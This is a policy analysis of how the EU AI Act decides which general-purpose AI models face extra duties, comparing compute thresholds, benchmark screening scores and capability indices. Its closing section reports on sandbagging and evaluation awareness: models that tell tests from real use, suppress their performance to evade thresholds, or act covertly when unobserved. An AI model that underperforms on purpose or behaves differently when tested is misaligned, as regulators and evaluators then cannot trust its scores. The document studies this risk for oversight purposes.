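The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that took 10^25 operations to reach two years ago takes about 1.6 × 10^24 today. Erben and colleagues respond that developers tend to use the savings to train larger models, and that compute at the frontier still grows faster than efficiency, though the measurements are uncertain.

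Whether this answer is good enough depends on the law's purpose. The EU's definition compares a model with today's leading models, so a company that uses less compute to reproduce the leading model of two years ago doesn't belong in the upper tier, and the compute threshold needn't be lowered to cover it. But if a law targets one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of the models that have it. The ability is no less dangerous in a model trained with less compute, although defences may have improved in the meantime.

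A training-compute threshold can miss a small model that matches today's leaders. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 critique that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues, who discuss her critique at length, reply that the Commission can designate such a model without lowering the threshold for everyone. It can, but only if someone has noticed what the model can do, so in the hardest cases the duty to test still depends on already knowing the model's capabilities.

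Distillation is one way to make a capable model that falls below the compute threshold. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", which gives it some of the benefit of the teacher's training without using as much compute. This is less worrying if the teacher is itself above the threshold, because its provider has then evaluated it and the student is usually weaker. But if the teacher belongs to a company outside the law's reach, the law may not have required anyone to evaluate either model.

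Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, has created a bigger problem for counting compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, the long first phase on general data. Post-training, the phase that follows, usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, so leaving it out seemed to matter little. Then DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of its compute budget for R1 on post-training and got a disproportionate improvement in reasoning. Counting only pre-training now looks much riskier, and the AI Act's cumulative total is the better choice on this point.

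Even a complete count of training compute can rank models' capabilities wrongly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. A threshold only has to separate models that need testing from those that don't, so this reversal does no harm when both models are well above it. But a threshold between them would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5, and the higher a legislature sets its threshold, the more likely it is to fall between leading models.

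A model can also become more capable after training, with no change to its training compute, by reasoning at length before it answers or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Erben and colleagues leave this later computing out of the count because they expect customers to do it. That is only partly true, since in their own example, OpenAI's o1, the developer built in the longer reasoning. Pistillo and colleagues consider counting the compute per request alongside the training total, but doubt this would be practical, because developers rarely publish that figure and less is known about how it relates to capability.

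Governor Newsom raised a broader objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of over $100 million. Newsom wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

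Good evidence supports his point about specialised models. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical warfare agents. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took very little compute compared with a leading language model. President Biden's order tried to address this with a separate 10^23 threshold for biological models, but it is hard to verify how much of a training set is biological. Pistillo and colleagues also concede that some dangerous models may need so little compute that no threshold is practical. The veto message is a strong argument against relying on compute alone, but a weaker one against using compute to find large general-purpose models while other rules cover the small ones.

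### Should the line move?

If leading developers use four to five times as much compute each year, and a fixed threshold is set at the size of the largest training run, the largest run will be ten times that size after about a year and a half. The number of models above the threshold also rises quickly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time they wrote. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would pass 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, but their range, from 25 to 2,007, is too wide to plan by. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross that threshold in the coming months, which suggests a number nearer the bottom of the range.

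Erben and colleagues advise raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and that the regulator lacks the staff to assess. Focusing on the most advanced models fits the Act, whose definition refers to them. The staffing argument is weaker, because Article 55 makes the provider carry out the evaluation. The AI Office has to review the results, which takes much less work, and it can choose which ones to read closely. A higher threshold would also miss more models, and a filter can't correct that error.

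A compute threshold could also move by formula, for instance by staying a factor of ten below the largest known training run. It would then keep pace with the frontier without new legislation. But a developer planning a run would know its own compute and not the threshold, because a rival's announcement could change the threshold at any time. That would remove much of the appeal of using compute. A company could also game the formula by publicising one enormous run to raise the threshold above its other models.

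Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would review the compute threshold twice a year and publish forecasts of future thresholds. At current growth rates, the largest training runs double in size within six months, so each review would have to set the threshold for the largest runs expected by the end of that period. The forecasts would help a company whose training run takes six months, though they wouldn't bind the regulator.

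### What the total leaves out

Using less compute generally makes a developer's model less capable, which is why Heim and Koessler rate the trigger as hard to evade. But a developer can also report less compute by counting less of what it used, with no loss of capability. The AI Act leaves a lot of this counting to interpretation. Its recital 111 includes all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and names pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

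Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. The second condition matters a great deal for reinforcement learning. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go, the search that produced each practice move took about 540 times as much computation as learning from the move. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

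Their test excludes abandoned experiments, which seems fair, since those add nothing directly to the finished model. It also excludes reusable synthetic data, which conflicts with the recital, as they acknowledge. Suppose Larkspur's model below the threshold took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, and its training data included 5 trillion tokens generated by another model with 400 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the data took 4 × 10^24 operations. Under the recital the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, but under the study's test Larkspur's model stays below the threshold. If Larkspur discarded nine samples for every one it kept, generating all of them took 4 × 10^25 operations, and someone has to decide whether the discarded samples count.

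The exclusion exists because a company that buys the same data may not know how much compute went into producing it, and two identical models shouldn't face different duties because one developer generated its own data. But the exclusion also gives developers an easy way to stay under the threshold, by moving work from training into data preparation.

Some of the study's other exclusions are smaller:

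- Providers needn't track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. If they left these out altogether, the real line would rise from 10^25 to as much as 1.25 × 10^25.
- A developer can build one large model by joining several finished ones. The study would count only the largest of them, so ten models at 10^25 each would count as 10^25 and not 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that this could hide compute, but they have seen no sign of anyone doing it for that purpose.
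- Some experimental designs replace most multiplications with much simpler steps. For one of these, the study suggests cutting the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would bring a model with Llama's parameters and tokens down to about 10^24. That factor comes from energy use, though, and saving energy is not the same as performing fewer operations. The study's annex would count operations equally at every level of precision, which closes most of this gap.

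Pistillo and colleagues also mention monitoring compute below the threshold, so that regulators can spot companies that split or outsource their training to stay under it. A broad definition of training compute helps too, with work excluded only where the provider can show that it didn't improve the model. This makes compute more laborious to count, but a company with a well-documented run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP has no grounds to contest the result, and most disputes would concern models near the threshold.

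### Models that somebody else has modified

Companies often train a finished model further. If the result counts as a new model, the company that changed it becomes a provider with its own duties. Lawmakers therefore again have to choose between basing the rule on a fact known in advance and basing it on a test of what the model can do.

In its guidelines, the Commission chose compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that, in principle, the question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or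 a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

A company that passes this mark has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick notes that any amount of further training by that provider counts as part of the same model, so a provider can't restart its count by calling an update a new model.

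The European Commission set the mark high on purpose, so that most fine-tuning would fall outside it. But compute is a worse guide to modifications than to whole models, because a small amount of well-aimed training can change a great deal. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, extra training worth about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. DeepSeek's post-training of R1, at a fifth of the total budget, came to about a quarter of what the earlier training had cost. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's model, it would have stayed under one third and owed nothing as a provider. (SB 1047 would have used a fixed figure instead, and treated a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. That is even further above what R1 took.)

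*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging whether a modified model is new by how far its behaviour has changed. The report was outside advice to the Joint Research Centre, as was the generality study by some of the same researchers. They would measure the original and the modified model on the same four cognitive domains and add up the differences. To use invented numbers, a modification that raises all four domains by 0.5 has a total change of 2, and one that raises a single domain by 1.5 has a total of 1.5. With a threshold of 1.8, only the first modification produces a new model. If the regulator used the largest change in any single domain instead, the second modification would count as the bigger one.

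They prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. That could close a gap in the one-third rule, which lets two companies each add 30% in turn without either becoming a provider. The sum closes this gap only if the regulator compares the latest version with the original.

They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. Their measure takes the agreement between the models and corrects it for the agreement that chance would produce:

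similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, an observed agreement of 0.8 and an expected agreement of 0.6 give a similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than between two unrelated models. This measure picks up narrow changes that leave the broad profile intact, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the broad profile, because breadth is what makes a model general-purpose. For safety, however, a targeted set of questions is better in at least one important case. If a company trains a model to be expert in a single dangerous field, the model's general profile barely changes, and targeted questions would be more likely to reveal the change.

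Either comparison brings back the circularity, but Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a way to avoid it. A regulator would take a few common methods of modification, apply each at several strengths to a set of existing models, and measure how much behaviour changes. If some simple property of the modification, such as its compute or the amount of data, predicts the change well enough, the regulator can base the threshold on that property. The regulator would then do the testing once, and companies could check whether a planned modification crosses the threshold before they start. Some methods change behaviour far more than others for the same compute, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, so a sound rule would probably need a different threshold for each common method, rather than the single threshold of one third that the Commission now uses.

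## Can a cheap benchmark test decide who gets the full one?

A screening test measures capability directly, so it can catch a strong model that falls below a compute threshold, and it costs a small fraction of what a full evaluation does. It greatly reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because the law still has to require someone to run the test. Benchmarks also stop being useful within a few years, and a badly run test can make a strong model look weak enough to exempt.

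### Four benchmarks, one score

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) work out the most developed version of the idea in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, and they leave open whether the Commission should use their method to classify models under the Act. They suggest a basket of six public benchmarks, and use four of them in a worked example:

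- MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, with ten possible answers to each question.
- GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, involve longer jobs, such as repairing bugs in real software.

They combine four results into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical technique for summarising a table with many columns. Their table has a row for each of 33 models and a column for each benchmark. They first rescale the four columns to have an average of zero and a similar spread. The technique then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum works as a rough measure of general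 ability. It captured 69% of the variation between models. The remaining 31% includes differences such as a model being much better at mathematics than at everything else.

Undoing the rescaling leaves a formula that anyone can apply to benchmark results written as fractions:

score = 2.60 × *K* + 3.27 × *G* + 2.30 × *M* + 1.98 × *H* − 5.25,

where *K* is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, *G* its result on GPQA-diamond, *M* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval.

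A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' results vary least on it, so a difference of one percentage point is larger relative to the spread. After adjustment for spread, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally.

The regulator then picks a reference model, and its score becomes the line. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration. GPT-4o got 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 47.6% on MATH-level-5 and 90.2% on HumanEval, so its score is

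2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98.

The study's own figure is 0.99 (0.993 in its table). The gap arises because the printed weights are rounded to two decimals. An error of up to 0.005 in each weight and in the constant can shift GPT-4o's score by almost 0.02. This doesn't matter in an illustration, but anyone who applied the printed formula would find that GPT-4o falls short of the line it defines. A regulation would have to publish the weights at full precision.

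Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version of the formula with roughly equal weights, which they expect to lose very little accuracy. In their table, the formula and a plain average of the four results place the same nine models at or above GPT-4o's level. A legislature might well prefer the simpler version because a provider's lawyers could calculate it by hand.

### Three steps to save money

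Most models are far from the frontier, so running every benchmark on them would be wasteful. The study therefore proposes three steps, with percentages given only as examples.

1. Run MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, assume that it lacks high-impact capabilities and stop.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. If the model scores below 40% and 45% respectively, stop.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and compare the combined score with the line.

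The first step screens out 19 of the 33 models. It isn't clear whether the second step screens out models that miss either of its two marks or only those that miss both. If missing one is enough, it screens out three more, and nine of the remaining 11 pass the final step. If a model must miss both, two more models reach the final step, but both fail it.

The steps and the formula can still give different results. Suppose a model matches OpenAI's o1-mini on three of the benchmarks but gets only 64% on MMLU-Pro. Its combined score would be about 2.2, well over the line, yet the first step would screen it out. A company that specialises in mathematics and programming could plausibly build such a model, so the first mark should be low enough to stop only models with no realistic chance of passing.

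The study suggests a rough limit of $1,000 per benchmark, or three days' work for one skilled person. All six benchmarks would then cost at most about $6,000 plus staff time. If a benchmark costs more than the limit, the regulator can choose a sample of its tasks, such as 50 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. But small samples are noisy. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, its score on 50 of them will typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance.

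### How much the result depends on the details

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by removing some of the data and checking whether the models stayed in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When they dropped any one benchmark, tau was between 0.91 and 0.93, so about 4% of model pairs swapped order. With only two benchmarks left, it was between 0.80 and 0.88. Removing 20 of the 33 models and recalculating barely changed the order of the rest, with an average tau of 0.98.

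So the ranking doesn't depend much on any one benchmark, though they call the analysis preliminary. However, a coverage trigger only has to put each model on the correct side of the line, and models close to the line are easy to misplace. The mildest of the study's noise tests randomly shifts each benchmark result, typically by 2.5 percentage points. Under the formula, that changes a model's combined score by about 0.13. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is 0.12 above the line and Mistral Large is 0.05 below it, so either could change sides.

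A regulator can deal with this by also sending models just under the line to a full evaluation. A margin of 0.2, for example, would add Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. The first step would need a margin too, because GPT-4o mini got 63.2% on MMLU-Pro and would otherwise have been excluded before anyone calculated its score.

### Compute and score side by side

The study gives no compute figures, but they can be estimated for some of its models from the parameter and training token counts that developers have published. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Qwen2.5-72B has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. The estimates below leave out later training phases.

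| Model | Combined score | Over the GPT-4o line? | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | Yes | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | No | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The two triggers give opposite results for all three models. Meta used more than eleven times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3, but Llama scored lower. The Qwen result is the least certain because the model is close to both thresholds. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data might put it over 10^25.

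A joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter suggests why such gaps are now common. Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely much more on other methods, such as distillation and training in reasoning. (Google has to comply with the compute threshold, so it has an interest in the question.)

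But the table doesn't prove that the compute threshold misses models that belong in the upper tier, because the choice of GPT-4o as the cutoff is arbitrary. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that by July 2025 a more realistic reference would have been OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their table has neither, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1, which scored 2.79. If that score is the cutoff, only o1-preview and o3-mini pass. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B drop out, so neither trigger puts them in the upper tier. Llama 3.1 405B still meets the compute threshold but not the score cutoff. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the choice of weights, and it is a legal and political decision, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge.

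A specialised model can escape both triggers. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it because of its unusual inputs and outputs and its state-of-the-art performance in its field. Whether a protein model is general-purpose is debatable, but a basket of examination questions and programming tasks can't measure what it does. Hobbhahn and colleagues make the same point about their own method, warning that programming benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

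### What went wrong with DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the kind of model that a screening test should catch. DeepSeek built it by training V3 further in reasoning, which added about a quarter to the compute. The total is roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU's threshold. In the study's table, R1 scored −2.66, third from the bottom and about 4.5 below V3.

R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and kept running out of tokens before submitting anything. Its score therefore mostly reflects the token limit rather than its ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures.

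This mistake would have exempted R1 at the first of the three steps. R1 got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, below the 65% mark, and that score looks plausible because Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, got 49.3%. R1's 7.1% on GPQA-diamond does reveal the failure, since guessing on that four-option test yields about 25%. But GPQA-diamond belongs to the second step, so nobody would have run it.

R1 probably wasn't the only model affected by broken tests. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields 10%, but 80.5% on HumanEval. Llama 2 13B scored exactly zero on three benchmarks. These scores also went into the averages behind the formula, so the broken tests slightly affected every other model's score.

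The study's instructions for running the question-and-answer benchmarks cover whether the model reasons step by step, how random its answers are and how many runs to average, but they don't set a token limit, the setting that ruined R1's result. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on how it runs that benchmark, key models performed significantly better when Epoch reran them in February 2026 with upgraded testing software and token limits. Epoch now allows two million tokens per task, not counting text that the model rereads, and says that models hit the limit only when something has gone wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop.

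Most mistakes in running a benchmark lower the score, and in a screening test a low score means exemption. So a model should be exempted only after a valid run. A regulator could require testers to report how many questions went unanswered, and reject the result if more than a few did. It could also run a second benchmark before exempting a model, which would have exposed the problem in R1's case. These checks deal with accidents, but it is harder to deal with a provider that wants a low score.

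### Who has to run it?

A screening test replaces an expensive measurement with a cheap one, but a provider that has run neither still doesn't know whether the full duty applies to it. The low price gives it little reason to find out, because providers that skip testing are mostly avoiding the consequences of a bad result, as Larkspur was.

The duty to run the screening test therefore has to fall on providers the law can identify without it. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models are a suitable class. The Commission's guidelines identify these models mainly by a training compute threshold of 10^23 operations. Any of these providers could easily afford a screening test that costs a few thousand dollars. The question is whether the Act lets the Commission require them to run one.

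Article 51(3), in the European Commission's online edition, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that supplement the benchmarks and indicators for classification. (A delegated act is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.) The Commission could use one to define "high-impact capabilities" by naming a basket of benchmarks and a threshold score. That would settle when a model belongs in the upper tier, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to run the benchmarks. It would still help indirectly, because a provider that failed to notify the Commission could hardly claim an honest mistake if it could have found out in a few days that its model qualified.

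Annex XI, on technical documentation, offers a more direct route, because Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend it by delegated act as technology develops. The Commission could add results on the named basket to the part that applies to every provider. Some providers would object that a duty to document tests isn't a duty to run them, and that a new testing duty needs a new law. The objection has some force, because the annex now requires detailed evaluation results only from providers in the upper tier. It would be safer for the Commission to ask the legislature to put the duty in Article 53 itself.

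Otherwise, the AI Office can do the testing. It needs no special power to test a model that the public can use or download. For any other model, it would have to use its powers under Articles 91 and 92. According to the study's guide, running all six benchmarks on 100 models would cost at most $600,000, and the three steps would reduce that considerably. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator set up the benchmarks once in Inspect, an open-source testing framework, which would also save staff time.

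Testing by the AI Office doesn't rely on the provider's honesty, but it usually comes after release, when any harm may already have begun. A benchmark score, whoever produces it, also can't replace compute as the trigger for duties that start before the model exists, such as giving notice of a large training run.

### How quickly the benchmarks wear out

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. Even in 2025, they thought that MMLU-Pro might be nearly saturated and that HumanEval plausibly was already, so half of their worked example was in doubt before it was published.

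SWE-bench Verified didn't last much longer as a test of the leading models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some of the automatic checks accepted only one way of writing a correct solution, and others required features missing from the task description. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

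OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. It used GPT-5 to probe three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

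Contamination can inflate a model's score on a screening test and send it to an unnecessary full evaluation. It can also let a capable model skip one, because the threshold comes from the reference model's score. If the reference model was trained on the answers and a new model wasn't, the new model can be just as capable and still fall below the threshold. Providers that carefully keep test questions out of their training data would then be more likely to avoid a full evaluation than those that don't.

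A new benchmark stays useful for less time than one might hope. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. It later reported that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it then audited that benchmark too.

Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose replacing saturated benchmarks and adjusting the cutoff every six months, with help from an expert group. That schedule would be hard for the EU to meet. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three, so one update could take effect just as the next was due. Even the compute threshold, a single number that dates from 2023, had still not been updated when Bertuzzi wrote about it in April 2026. To keep the benchmarks current, the legislature would probably have to set only the method in law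 and let the AI Office choose them.

Private benchmarks would stay useful for longer, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. The study suggests using hidden test sets, or a service through which the regulator runs secret questions. But if the questions are secret, a provider can't check its own model before deciding whether to notify, and the rule loses some of the predictability that makes compute attractive as a trigger. A reasonable compromise would be to publish one set of questions for self-assessment and keep a similar set hidden for checking the results.

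### Would an index last longer?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is designed to survive the loss of any one benchmark. It combines 41 of them into a single scale, as Epoch AI explains, and two models don't have to take the same tests to be comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. For every benchmark there is an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

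expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply results rise. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2 (both invented). A model at 140 should get 50%, one at 150 about 88%, and one at 160 about 98%. This benchmark would barely distinguish a model at 160 from one at 170, but a harder benchmark would. As long as enough models have taken both, the method can place the two benchmarks on the same scale.

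*Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the scale is fixed at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A law could set its threshold relative to the highest score, for instance by covering every model within 10 points of it. If GPT-5 had the highest score, the law would cover GPT-5 mini on its medium setting, which scores 142, but not GPT-5 nano on its high setting, which scores 139. A relative threshold fits the EU's definition better than a fixed basket of benchmarks does, because it would rise with the most advanced models and old benchmarks could be dropped without breaking the scale.

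However, the index is hard to interpret. Epoch AI itself calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with a measure used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A provider in court could argue about what a task of a given length involves, but would find it much harder to explain what a difference of three index points means. Epoch publishes the code for its method, so other researchers can at least check the calculation.

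The index would need some changes before a law could rely on it. Because it estimates all the models and benchmarks together, new data about one model can slightly shift another's value, so a provider near the threshold could enter or leave the upper tier without changing anything. Freezing an edition every six months would prevent this. A public body would also have to adopt the index or produce its own, since a private institute shouldn't be able to change a company's legal duties by revising its index.

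The index also doesn't remove the circularity, because it can rate a model only after somebody has run enough benchmarks on it. An obscure model below the compute threshold may have no published results. Using the index as a trigger would be a better way to interpret the results of a screening test, but it would still need a rule about who runs the test.

### An optional route for providers

Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, wants a capabilities-based approach to systemic risk over the long term. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes one now as an optional alternative to compute. The paper calls capability evaluations the best metric in principle, but concedes that the law cannot rely fully on benchmarks because they saturate too quickly and lack common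 standards. It also proposes raising the compute threshold to 10^26.

If the capability test is optional and the choice belongs to the provider, each provider will pick the trigger that exempts its model. One with a large but mediocre model will choose the capability test, and one with a small but excellent model will stay with compute. In the comparison above, Llama 3.1 405B would leave the upper tier and neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Qwen2.5-72B would enter it. The position paper rightly criticises the compute trigger both for covering too many weak models and for missing strong ones trained with little compute, but an optional capability test corrects only the first error.

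Providers of large but mediocre models can already contest their classification, and their evidence can include benchmark results, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An agreed set of benchmarks would make those decisions faster and more predictable, which is a fair thing for industry to want. But a high score on the same benchmarks should also place a model in the upper tier, however little compute its provider used.

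The position paper also proposes a looser test for modified models. A draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, would have exempted some modified versions of an already assessed model from repeating the safety work. One condition was that the new version score no higher than the original on any general benchmark. The position paper would require this only in a majority of relevant categories, and lists six, including software engineering and the ability to act autonomously. A modified model could then improve sharply in those two, match the original in the other four, and still avoid a new assessment. A large gain in one or two areas may be what testers need to examine, since the law is concerned with dangerous capabilities.

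## Can a low score be trusted?

A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one. If a model solves a hard task without cheating, it has the ability that the task requires. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may be flawed. Developers usually want to find and fix flawed tests because they want their models to look good, but when a high score triggers testing duties, some of them have a reason to leave a flawed test alone.

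### When a low score pays

In July 2026, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of its leading models, did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its staff traced much of the problem to two settings, changed them, and published the better result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it advertised a score of 99.9% on the same benchmark. Companies that compete for customers normally try to fix low scores and advertise high ones.

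A coverage trigger adds a reward for scoring just under the line. Keep *C* for the cost of being covered, *F* for the fine and *q* for the chance of discovery, and write *L* for the sales and reputation that a low score costs the developer. A developer that cares only about money will underperform if

*C* > *L* + *q*(*F* + *C*).

*C* appears on the right too because a developer that gets caught still has to comply.

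The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the real penalty. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. (The 3% limit is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.) The same ceiling applies to a provider that gives misleading information in response to a Commission request, or that refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. Larkspur might argue that an honest failure to test wasn't negligent, but it couldn't make that argument if it had deliberately arranged a low score.

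Suppose Larkspur has a turnover of €200 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million. Coverage would cost it €5 million, a mediocre score would cost it €1 million in lost sales, and it estimates a 5% chance of discovery. If discovered, it would pay both the fine and the cost of coverage, or €20 million. Underperforming therefore has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = €2 million and saves €5 million. Honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeded 20%.

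For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. If the other figures stay the same, a 0.7% chance of discovery is enough to deter the company. But the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, so the actual fine may be far lower. Coverage may also cost a large company much more than €5 million if the extra duties delay a launch. If the delay brings the cost to €100 million, even the maximum fine deters the company only when the chance of discovery is above 14%.

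*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for a party that can mislead an auditor. It adds that the auditor doesn't have to catch every false report, as long as it also rejects claims it can't verify. For a screening test, this means a developer shouldn't be exempted if its low score can't be verified.

### Four sources of a misleading score

A score can be too low because the developer made the model perform worse on the test, the testers drew out too little of its ability, somebody made a mistake, or the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A regulator that sees only the score can't tell which of these happened.

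Making a model worse on purpose is plain deception. Weak elicitation is harder to judge, because a developer can test its ordinary model, report the result accurately, and still get a low score by giving the model few tools and little time. It may do this to keep the score low or only to save money. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the standard in the EU's Code of Practice, under which signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match what a potential misuser could do. But that standard governs evaluations of models already in the upper tier, not the test that decides whether a model belongs there.

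An honest mistake can look the same from outside as a deliberately lowered score, as with the token limit that ruined DeepSeek-R1's benchmark results. But an honest developer will correct the mistake once somebody points it out.

The fourth source, often called evaluation awareness, doesn't require bad intentions or mistakes by the developer. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model able to suppress its own performance could evade capability thresholds such as those in the EU's AI Act. One ability this would require is telling tests from real use, and frontier models can often do that. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would identify the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Among each company's models, the newest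 did best.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers introduced such reasoning. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

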